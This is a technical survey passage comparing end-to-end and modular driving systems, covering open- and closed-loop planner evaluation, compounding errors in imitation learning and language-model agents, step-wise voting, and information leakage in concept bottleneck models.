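On this test, planning does not need the chain but benefits from intermediate targets, as Gülçehre and Bengio's network did. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that separate branches did worse than planning alone. The two groups used different image networks and scoring, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

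An engineer can still inspect the boxes and lanes that PARA-Drive outputs, but because the system produces them in parallel with the planned path, correcting one of them would not change the path.

Weng and colleagues also measured how much a planner loses when it has to rely on boxes. They gave it only the forecasting module's output, without the shared grid. With boxes, the collision rate was 0.97%, and with the module's vectors it was 0.14%, almost the same as with the full grid. Neither version had any collisions one second ahead, but at three seconds the rates were 3.94% with boxes and 0.46% with vectors. The vectors may also contain information about the road itself, which boxes around other vehicles do not, so lost detail about each vehicle may not explain the whole gap.

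All of these results come from tests on recorded drives. *DriveTransformer* (2025), which presents another system that runs its tasks in parallel, argues that such tests cannot reflect PARA-Drive's actual planning ability. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) makes the same point about UniAD.

### How recorded drives can flatter a planner

In an open-loop test, the system plans at each moment of a recorded drive, but its plans never move the car. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that a system can do well on such a test without any sensor data about the road. They built Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's speed, acceleration, turning rate and driving command. The table compares Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, another jointly trained system, in versions whose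 planners also receive data on the car's motion.

| System | Distance, metres | Collisions, % | Plans crossing a curb, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

In nearly 74% of the nuScenes data, the car is going straight, so its current motion predicts the next three seconds very well. Li and colleagues added the measure of curb crossings because the usual scores barely penalize driving off the road. They also used it to show that UniAD's final correction step raised curb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83% in the official version.

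Replacing all of VAD's camera images with blank ones cut its detection score to zero, but raised its average distance from the human driver's path only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. Halving the speed reading, with the cameras working normally, raised the distance to 3.19 metres. The planner evidently relied far more on the speed reading than on the cameras.

Intermediate tasks are difficult to judge by their average effect. When Li and colleagues added mapping to a simple planner that did not receive the car's motion, the planner's average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. But curb crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, and collisions during turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only 13% of the test, so they have little effect on the average.

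Weng and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about replay. They selected 686 moments when the car was turning or changing lanes. In these moments, a planner without cameras had a collision rate of 0.94%, compared with 0.05% for a version of PARA-Drive that also received data on the car's motion. Replay can therefore expose a planner that ignores the road, provided the test contains enough difficult moments.

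Scoring rules can matter as much as the choice of scenes. UniAD and VAD reported average distances of 1.03 and 0.72 metres, but VAD's figure averaged in the smaller errors from earlier moments. Under UniAD's rules, Weng and colleagues measured 1.08 metres for UniAD and 1.07 for VAD. Those rules also counted 0.38% of the human driver's own paths as collisions, because they used a coarse grid and ignored the angle of the car. The evaluation skips those moments when scoring a system, but differences in collision rate of a few tenths of a percentage point are still hard to trust.

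### Letting the planner drive

In a closed-loop test, the car carries out each plan, and the next plan starts from wherever the car ends up. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested the same planners in both open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches the human driver's path over eight seconds, while the closed-loop score rewards progress and comfort and penalizes collisions and leaving the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

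| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learned | 84 | 92 |

(The closed-loop scores are for simulated traffic that reacts to the car.)

IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, dates from 2000. It follows the centre of a lane and sets the car's acceleration with one formula:

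$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\left(\frac{v}{v_{\text{target}}}\right)^{k} - a\left(\frac{m}{g}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\text{target}}$ is the target speed, $g$ is the gap to the vehicle in front and $m$ is the safety margin. Engineers choose the constants $a$ and $k$. On an empty road at low speed, the car accelerates at nearly $a$. As it approaches its target speed or the vehicle in front, the subtracted terms grow until the car stops accelerating or brakes. This simple rule outperformed every learned planner in the comparison.

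PDM-Closed extends the rule by generating 15 candidate paths, one for each combination of five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their current velocity, then chooses the highest-scoring one.

PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can double without any change in how it drives. It takes PDM-Closed's path and uses a small network to adjust only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller never uses that part, so the two planners drive identically, yet the adjustment raises the open-loop score from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 but the closed-loop score fell to 58.

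The two tests rank planners differently for several reasons. A planner that safely chooses a different lane from the human driver will do badly in replay, although it may drive well. Small errors also matter more when nothing resets the car. Suppose a planner lets the car drift 5 cm to the left every second. In replay, each plan starts from the human driver's position, so the error after three seconds is only 15 cm. When the car drives itself, it is 1.5 metres off course after 30 seconds and may be in a situation that the planner's training data never covered.

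In replay, the car's recorded speed can also reveal what the human driver is about to do. If the human has started braking for a red light, the falling speed indicates that the car is about to stop. When the car drives itself, its speed results from the planner's own earlier plans, so a planner that depends heavily on speed may continue what it was already doing.

The results do not show that a classical stack drives better than an end-to-end system. Every planner in the comparison received perfect information about the road and other vehicles, so the test did not include perception errors. PDM-Closed also chooses its path using a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's score, and it cannot change lanes. The simulated traffic is unrealistic too. Even the human driver's recorded path scores only 80 when the other vehicles react, partly because the simulated controller sometimes drifts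 from the path it is given.

### Does more data help?

Supporters of end-to-end driving often argue that these systems will keep improving as their makers collect more data. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, using 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Their model produces a three-second path from camera images, the car's current motion and a driving command, without intermediate tasks such as tracking or mapping.

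In replay, the error at the end of the path kept falling. With the largest error set to 1, they fitted the curve

$$\text{error} = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396},$$

where $x$ is the number of hours. At 8,192 hours this gives about 0.58, so even unlimited data would reduce the error by only another 7% or so. They estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000. But these figures apply to a small image network. A network about twice the size needed only around 3,000 hours to match what the smaller one achieved with 8,192.

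When the model drove in a simulator, the benefit of extra training data ended much sooner. The average distance before the car left the road increased up to 256 hours of data and then levelled off at about one kilometre. Adjusting the training images to look more like the simulator's did not help, and neither did enlarging the part of the smaller model that plans the path. Naumann and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the car reaching positions that the human drivers in the data never reached, and suggest adding examples of recovery from them.

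One kilometre between failures is very poor, but the model had at most 31.5 million parameters and was far simpler than a commercial system. The simulator tests covered only two motorway routes with little traffic. The study did not include a modular system, so it cannot show whether one would have made better use of the data.

### Which design to choose

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), the most recent comparison of the two architectures, reviews earlier work and includes no driving experiments. It proposes 12 yes-or-no questions to help engineers choose a design, such as whether the law requires them to be able to trace decisions, whether rare situations are common where the car will drive, and whether components will need separate updates. Each "yes" counts as a vote for one or more designs.

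Kapse applied the questions to ten existing systems, from 1989 to 2023. The method's result matched the actual design for four of them, partly matched it for three, including UniAD, and did not match it for the other three. Its scoring is heavily tilted against end-to-end designs. End-to-end imitation learning and end-to-end reinforcement learning can each receive only one vote, while a modular design can receive seven and a hybrid six, so the method classified all six end-to-end systems in the sample as something else. Even a perfect match would show only that the method reproduces designers' choices, not that those choices made driving safer.

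The categories also overlap. Kapse lists UniAD as end-to-end, but UniAD has modules with readable outputs, and the 12 questions pointed to a hybrid design. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that recent systems commonly expose the variables needed for planning and safety checks. It also warns that failures can be harder to trace in a unified model than in a modular one.

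Companies describe a similar range of designs. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a jointly trained model whose parts exchange learned vectors. The model also produces structured outputs, such as objects and lanes, which Waymo uses to check the planned path. Tesla's early 2024 release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software described a single end-to-end network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers, also favours end-to-end learning, arguing that it makes systems easier to move to new cities and vehicles.

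Mobileye argues for separate, redundant systems, with one driving by cameras alone and another by radar and lidar. A dangerous error should then require both to fail at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's sample-complexity argument uses the same reasoning, and both arguments depend on failures being nearly independent.

These are the companies' own accounts of their designs, and they do not establish which design is safest. Crash rates from their fleets cannot establish this either, because fleets differ in their sensors, maps, operating areas, speeds and weather, and in whether a person supervises from the driver's seat or helps remotely. A low crash rate may be good evidence that the whole operation is safe, but it cannot separate the effects of joint training, extra sensors and a cautious choice of streets. To isolate the effect of the architecture, a company would have to train both kinds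 of software on the same data and run them in the same cars on the same roads.

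## Errors that build up over time in a single policy or agent

End-to-end training can remove the interfaces inside a driving system, but each action still determines what the cameras see next, so small errors can build up as the car drifts off course. This can happen in a single network as easily as in a cascade. Theorists have worked out how fast the damage can grow when a policy learns by imitating an expert, and their answers range from no growth to exponential growth. For language-model agents, the evidence on this question comes mainly from tests.

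### The square of the horizon

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to imitate an expert, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy is wrong with probability $e$ per step in the situations the expert encounters. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to $eH^2$, which grows with the square of the number of steps.

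Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. In the worst case the policy never gets back on track and pays the full cost for the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected extra cost is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} e(1-e)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; e\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \;\le\; eH^2.$$

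With $e = 0.001$, the sum is 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 368 for a task of 1,000 steps, so making the task ten times as long makes the sum 75 times as large. If each mistake affected only one step and the policy then carried on normally, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 1, so almost all of the loss comes from failing to recover.

### Collecting corrections where the learner goes wrong

More demonstrations may not help, because a good expert seldom gets into the situations from which the policy has to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. DAgger first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. That policy then acts, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. A new policy learns from the old and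 new data together, and the cycle repeats.

This addresses training mismatch in much the same way as training a translation model on a recognizer's real output. Let $e$ now be the error rate in the situations that the learned policy itself reaches, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uHe$. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and this bound grows only in proportion to $H$. If a wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound again grows with $H^2$.

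Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each adding one lap of data. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free.

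DAgger produced a smaller gain in a handwriting recognizer that used its guess at each letter to help read the next. The recognizer's accuracy was 83.6% when trained with correct previous letters and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. Errors were less likely to compound because a wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input.

The method needs an expert who can label unfamiliar situations on demand. That was easy in the Mario game, where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It is harder when a person has to label situations such as a car leaving the road.

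### Why later theorems give different answers

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case the loss grows with $H^2$ for every method, even if the learner can question the expert while it acts. With $N$ demonstrations and $|S|$ possible states, the loss is at least of order $|S|H^2/N$. In their construction, any action other than the expert's sends the learner to a dead end, where it earns no reward and can learn nothing more for the rest of the run. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because $u$ is large when nobody can recover from a dead end.

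A learner that knows how its actions change the situation can plan how to recover from mistakes. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) showed that this knowledge reduces the growth in error to $H^{1.5}$, and that no method can do better in general when there are at least three states.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a much milder result for plain behaviour cloning, without any corrections from the expert. Their version uses log loss, the standard training objective for language models, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The argument counts whole runs instead of steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Until the first disagreement they would follow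 the same path, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is acting. A run without disagreement loses nothing, and any other run loses at most $R$, the largest total reward available. Therefore

$$\text{loss} \le R\rho.$$

This agrees with the classical bound. If the policy errs with probability $e$ per step, $\rho$ is at most $He$. With rewards of up to 1 per step, $R = H$, so $R\rho$ is at most $eH^2$. But when the policy is trained with log loss on $n$ demonstrations, $\rho$ is at most of order $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses between. If $|\Pi|$ does not depend on $H$, the lost reward grows at most in proportion to $H$. If the total reward is also fixed, as when a task gives reward only for the final result, the bound on lost reward does not grow with $H$.

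The lower bound from 2020 still holds because its setting lets the expert follow a different rule at every step. The learner then has so many possible policies that $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$, which makes the overall growth quadratic again. Foster and colleagues get linear growth when the same parameters govern every step, as in nearly all practical systems. Their result also requires a deterministic expert and a network that can represent the expert's policy. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon. In simulations of a walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to a fixed total, longer tasks did not increase the loss.

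The theoretical guarantees do not extend to continuous actions, which the simulated walking robot and most other robots use. These guarantees require the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is possible for a word or a chess move, but a predicted joint angle will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, $H$. In their worst case, the error in use is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the error on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

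Errors can build up over time even in a stable system, where the effect of any single disturbance dies away quickly. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other system, so a learner that copies the expert closely enough will destabilize one of the two. The result applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time from the current state, and whose only randomness, if any, is noise with the same distribution in every state. The learner must also be unable to practise in the system or question the expert.

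Common techniques in robotics break some of these conditions. In a simulation of the hard case, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise, drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning. Carrying out four or eight actions before taking a new observation reduced the drift further. They also proved that behaviour cloning works well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth of the error.

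### A half-life for language-model agents

Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so the exponential result does not apply to them directly. Most of the evidence about how their errors build up comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

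Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, with the time horizon $T$ as its half-life:

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = 0.5^{\,t/T}.$$

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate. In early 2025 the best agent in METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human 59 minutes. A constant failure rate would then give 80% success on 19-minute tasks, while METR's estimate for 80% success was 15 minutes. For 99% success, the predicted task length is only 51 seconds.

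Humans did not fit the curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours.)

By February 2026, new analysis had changed Ord's mind about the agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a model that adds a parameter $k$, changing the exponent from $t/T$ to $(t/T)^k$. With $k = 1$ the hazard is constant, and with a smaller $k$ it falls during the task. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans, which imply the following success rates.

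| Length of task | Constant hazard | $k = 0.6$ (agents) | $k = 0.37$ (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal to the time horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the time horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

For a given time horizon, a falling hazard means the agent succeeds more often on very long tasks, but less often on short ones, than it would with a constant hazard. If the horizon is one hour, the longest task the agent could complete 99% of the time drops from 52 seconds to about 3. The 3-second estimate is very uncertain. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and allows tasks about 20 times as long at 99% reliability.

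### Is the hazard really falling?

A success curve can flatten out simply because tasks differ in difficulty, so flattening does not by itself show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent's success rate per hour of work is 90% on half of all tasks and 10% on the other half, and that both rates stay constant. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks it completes 81% of the first kind and 1% of the second, or 41% overall. If its hourly success rate were 50% on every task, it would complete only 25% of two-hour tasks.

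Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. A curve with $k = 0.6$ is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Running the same task twice helps distinguish these possibilities. In the example, two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time. If all tasks were equally difficult, the figure would be 25%. Zhao applies this reasoning to another group's figures for repeated runs in METR's data and finds a $k$ of about 1.6 within tasks, which means that the hazard rises.

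That conclusion requires the first hour of a long task to be as easy as a one-hour task, and Zhao found a case where this is false. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next step. The 24-step problems were the first halves of the 48-step ones. In 800 runs at each length, the model got the first 24 steps right 697 times when they were the whole problem but 573 times when they were half of it. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop. In both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused the largest part of the drop. The models are small and the task is artificial, but the result casts doubt on any reading of METR's curve as a hazard within tasks.

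A model's own mistakes can also make later steps harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. The models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context, and the length of the context alone did not explain this. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It resembles the cloned policy's problem, except that the mistakes affect the text the model continues from rather than the car's position on the road. Larger models were no less prone to it, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

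### Must long tasks fail?

Critics of language models have often argued that long outputs are bound to go wrong, because if each step fails with probability $e$, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $(1-e)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. This calculation, like the one for a three-stage cascade, assumes that errors are independent and that later steps can't correct earlier ones.

Agents nevertheless complete far longer tasks than they used to. An agent with a 59-minute half-life fails at a rate of about 1.2% per minute and has a 0.4% chance of completing eight hours of work. By late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's early trend, a doubling every seven months, would alone have raised the 59 minutes to nearly nine hours by December 2026.

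The formula permits this because $e$ can fall. To have a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, an agent needs a failure rate of about 0.14% per minute. Sinha and colleagues point out that small improvements per step let an agent complete much longer tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing, from 69 to 138.

The argument is much weaker if every token counts as a step. A 50% chance of completing a 100,000-token task would then require fewer than seven errors per million tokens. Coding agents make mistakes more often than that, but they can run the code, read the error message and fix the problem. The chance of success therefore depends on the rate of uncorrected mistakes. If an agent fixes 90% of its mistakes, it can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

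### Voting on every step

Error correction can be far more powerful when a system applies it to each step separately. With an error rate of 0.001, the chance of a clean run falls to one half at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.999} \approx 693 \text{ steps}.$$

Now suppose three independent attempts vote on each step, and count the step as wrong if at least two of them are wrong. The error rate becomes

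$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 \approx 0.000003,$$

and even odds come at about 231,000 steps. Three times the work buys more than 300 times the length. A million steps would still succeed only about 5% of the time, but with five votes per step the figure is 99%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system called MAKER that puts this into practice. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. For each move, MAKER collected votes from separate language-model calls until one answer led by a set margin. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

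The design is a cascade with over a million stages. Each call received the current position of the discs, so the interface passed on everything the next move required. The calls did not see the full history, which leaves little room for self-conditioning. But the puzzle is unusually well suited to this design, because the prompt supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to work out how to divide up the task, and every move had one right answer in a fixed format.

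Voting helps much less when the attempts share their errors. Suppose 1% of a model's errors are ones that every attempt would make, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous. If the overall error rate is 0.001, one step in 100,000 then goes wrong however many attempts vote. With three votes, the model has even odds of completing about 54,000 steps without an error, compared with 231,000 if the errors were independent, and no number of votes can raise this beyond about 69,000. Voting achieves nothing in the extreme case where the model always fails on one kind of step, which makes up 0.1% of all steps, and never fails on any other.

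Many steps in real work also produce answers that a system cannot easily compare or check. Two good designs for a program may share almost no code, so a simple vote cannot choose between them. Tests can show whether the program runs, but they may not show whether it is what the customer wanted. Unchecked steps keep their original error rate. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, an agent that corrected every other mistake would still have only a 50% chance of correctly finishing a task with 693 unchecked steps.

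## What joint training does to a readable intermediate stage

MAKER could vote on each move because the position of the discs always had one correct description. Checking an intermediate result is useful only if the result still matches its label. Joint training can break that match because it adjusts the early stages to improve the final output, and sometimes the easiest way to do so is to pass along information that the label doesn't describe. Researchers have measured this effect in image classifiers, pairs of translation models and chains of language-model calls.

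### Naming the features first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built two-stage image classifiers. The first stage predicts concepts, which are named features that people have labelled in the training images. The second stage predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as whether the wing is black.

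They trained the two stages in three ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the correct concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the finished first stage's predictions, which avoids training mismatch. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimize

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{concept}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much errors in the concepts count. The table compares these models with an unconstrained network that learned from final answers only. X-ray errors are root mean square errors, and bird errors are percentages.

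| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Unconstrained | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

(The unconstrained network has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from a linear probe on its internal vectors.)

The interface did not increase the final prediction error on the X-rays. On the birds, it increased the error by about 6.5 percentage points with independent training, and joint training removed most of that increase. Joint training barely changed the concept errors, so by this measure it did not harm the interface.

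A person can also correct a concept in these models and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this with an oracle test that replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. On X-rays, correcting just two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, because its second stage had learned from true concepts. Corrections also helped most with independent training on the birds, though it took several to gain much. (The bird results are optimistic, since every bird of a species had the same concept labels whatever the individual looked like.)

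One jointly trained X-ray model performed slightly worse when the true concepts replaced its predicted ones. Koh and colleagues had set $\lambda$, the weight on concept errors in the training loss, to 0.01 instead of 1, so those errors had little effect on training. The second stage must have learned to use information in the predicted concept scores other than the concepts themselves.

### How 0.6 and 0.9 can both mean "present"

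Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two equally common species using a single concept, "has a crest". Both species have a crest, so the true label is always "present", and a second stage that received only this label would be right half the time. Joint training can lead the first stage to output 0.6 for one species and 0.9 for the other. Concept accuracy is still 100%, because any score above 0.5 counts as "present", but the second stage can identify the species every time by checking whether the score is above 0.75.

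This is leakage, which occurs when an interface carries information other than what its labels say. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal condition for one form of it. With $C$ for the true concept, $\hat{C}$ for the model's score and $Y$ for the final answer, the score leaks information about the task if

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y).$$

In the example, the true label carries 0 bits about the species and the score carries 1 bit. Because of leakage, correcting a score can also make the final prediction wrong. If a person sees a crest in the photograph and changes a score of 0.6 to 1, the second stage switches from the right species to the wrong one.

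The joint objective penalizes this leak very little. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for a feature that is always present give an average concept loss of $(0.51 + 0.11)/2 \approx 0.31$, but they let the task loss fall from $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to almost zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the concept loss adds only 0.003 to the total. The leak lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.2. But scores of 0.98 and 0.99 could carry the same bit with a concept loss of 0.015, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 46 to discourage that. A heavier penalty can therefore shrink the differences between scores without removing the information, provided the second stage can magnify small differences.

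Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage in the X-ray models, using the same $\lambda$ as Koh and colleagues. They trained models with only one concept in the interface and compared each with a predictor given that concept's true value. Averaged over the ten concepts, the error was 0.69 with the true value, 0.68 with independent training, 0.64 with sequential training and 0.47 with joint training. In the most extreme case, a jointly trained model had an error of 0.44 with a concept whose true value gave 0.80. Joint training with all ten concepts gave 0.42, which is only slightly better, so the single score must have carried a lot of other information about the knee.

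They also mapped which pixels affected each concept in the bird models. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. Joint training can't be the only cause, because the independently trained models did the same. A likely explanation is that the labels were the same for every bird of a species, so a network that recognizes the species from its head already knows what label to give the wing. (Margeloiu and colleagues also allow that the mapping methods may be unsuited to these models.)

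### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the first stage leaks even in sequential training, where it finishes learning before the final task is introduced and so its training does not reward leakage. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and the true labels were useless for the task. A second stage that received the first stage's scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

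The scores are useful because they vary with how far an image is from counting as a 4 or a 5. This distance happens to follow the main direction along which the images differ, and using that direction alone gets 86% of the answers right. Leakage here is a by-product of passing on a continuous score.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested two other remedies. One was to give the interface spare capacity to hold information that the named concepts leave out. They built a task whose answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent features are present, and gave a jointly trained model labels for only two of them. The model scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model using only the two true labels could score at most 0.875, so the scores for the two named features also carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled third slot did not fix this, because the slot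 did not reliably learn the missing feature and sometimes picked up information about the other two.

The remaining remedy was concept whitening, which makes the parts of the interface uncorrelated. Each part could still be used to predict every concept, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if $a$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $a$ and $a^2$ have zero correlation, although $a$ determines $a^2$.

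### Closing the leak

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that the unrounded scores add beyond what the rounded scores provide. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage also happens with binary concepts, although it is weaker. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about an image.

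In the bird task, eight binary values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 species its own code. If eight of the 112 concepts became such a code and were wrong half the time as descriptions, the average concept error would rise by only about 3.6 percentage points.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training requires each part of the interface to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. They add a penalty on information beyond the concept, and report that the resulting interfaces are easier to interpret and provide a sounder basis for corrections.

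Leakage does not lower a model's accuracy, and concept accuracy doesn't expose it, so other work concentrates on detecting it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts gives better answers, those concepts must contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead gives the true concepts to a second stage that has already been trained. A stage that uses the concepts' meaning should do at least as well with the true concepts as with predicted ones, and the X-ray model with the low $\lambda$ fails this test. The paper also tests models on scrambled concepts, where a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage on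 either test, while an existing model that passes continuous scores to its second stage leaked strongly.

If some of a model's accuracy comes from a leak, closing the leak must lower its accuracy. The size of the loss depends mainly on whether the named concepts are sufficient for the task. The ten true X-ray concepts together give an error of only 0.16, so a model that predicted them well would gain little from leaking. With a single concept, a leak-free interface loses most of the difference between 0.47 and 0.69. On the birds, Koh and colleagues also tried passing on probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1, instead of the joint model's usual unbounded scores. Corrections then worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

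An interface can also improve accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each species onto its own type of background for training, then changed the pairings for testing. The unconstrained network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% for both the jointly and the independently trained models.

### When "punk" means "child"

A concept score can hide information in its decimals. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested whether an interface made of text, which has no decimals, is safer. They used a cascade that translates French into English and the English into German. They first trained the two translation models separately on transcripts of talks, then together on photo captions, with a target only for the German output. They used English versions of the captions only to measure what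 happened to the intermediate English.

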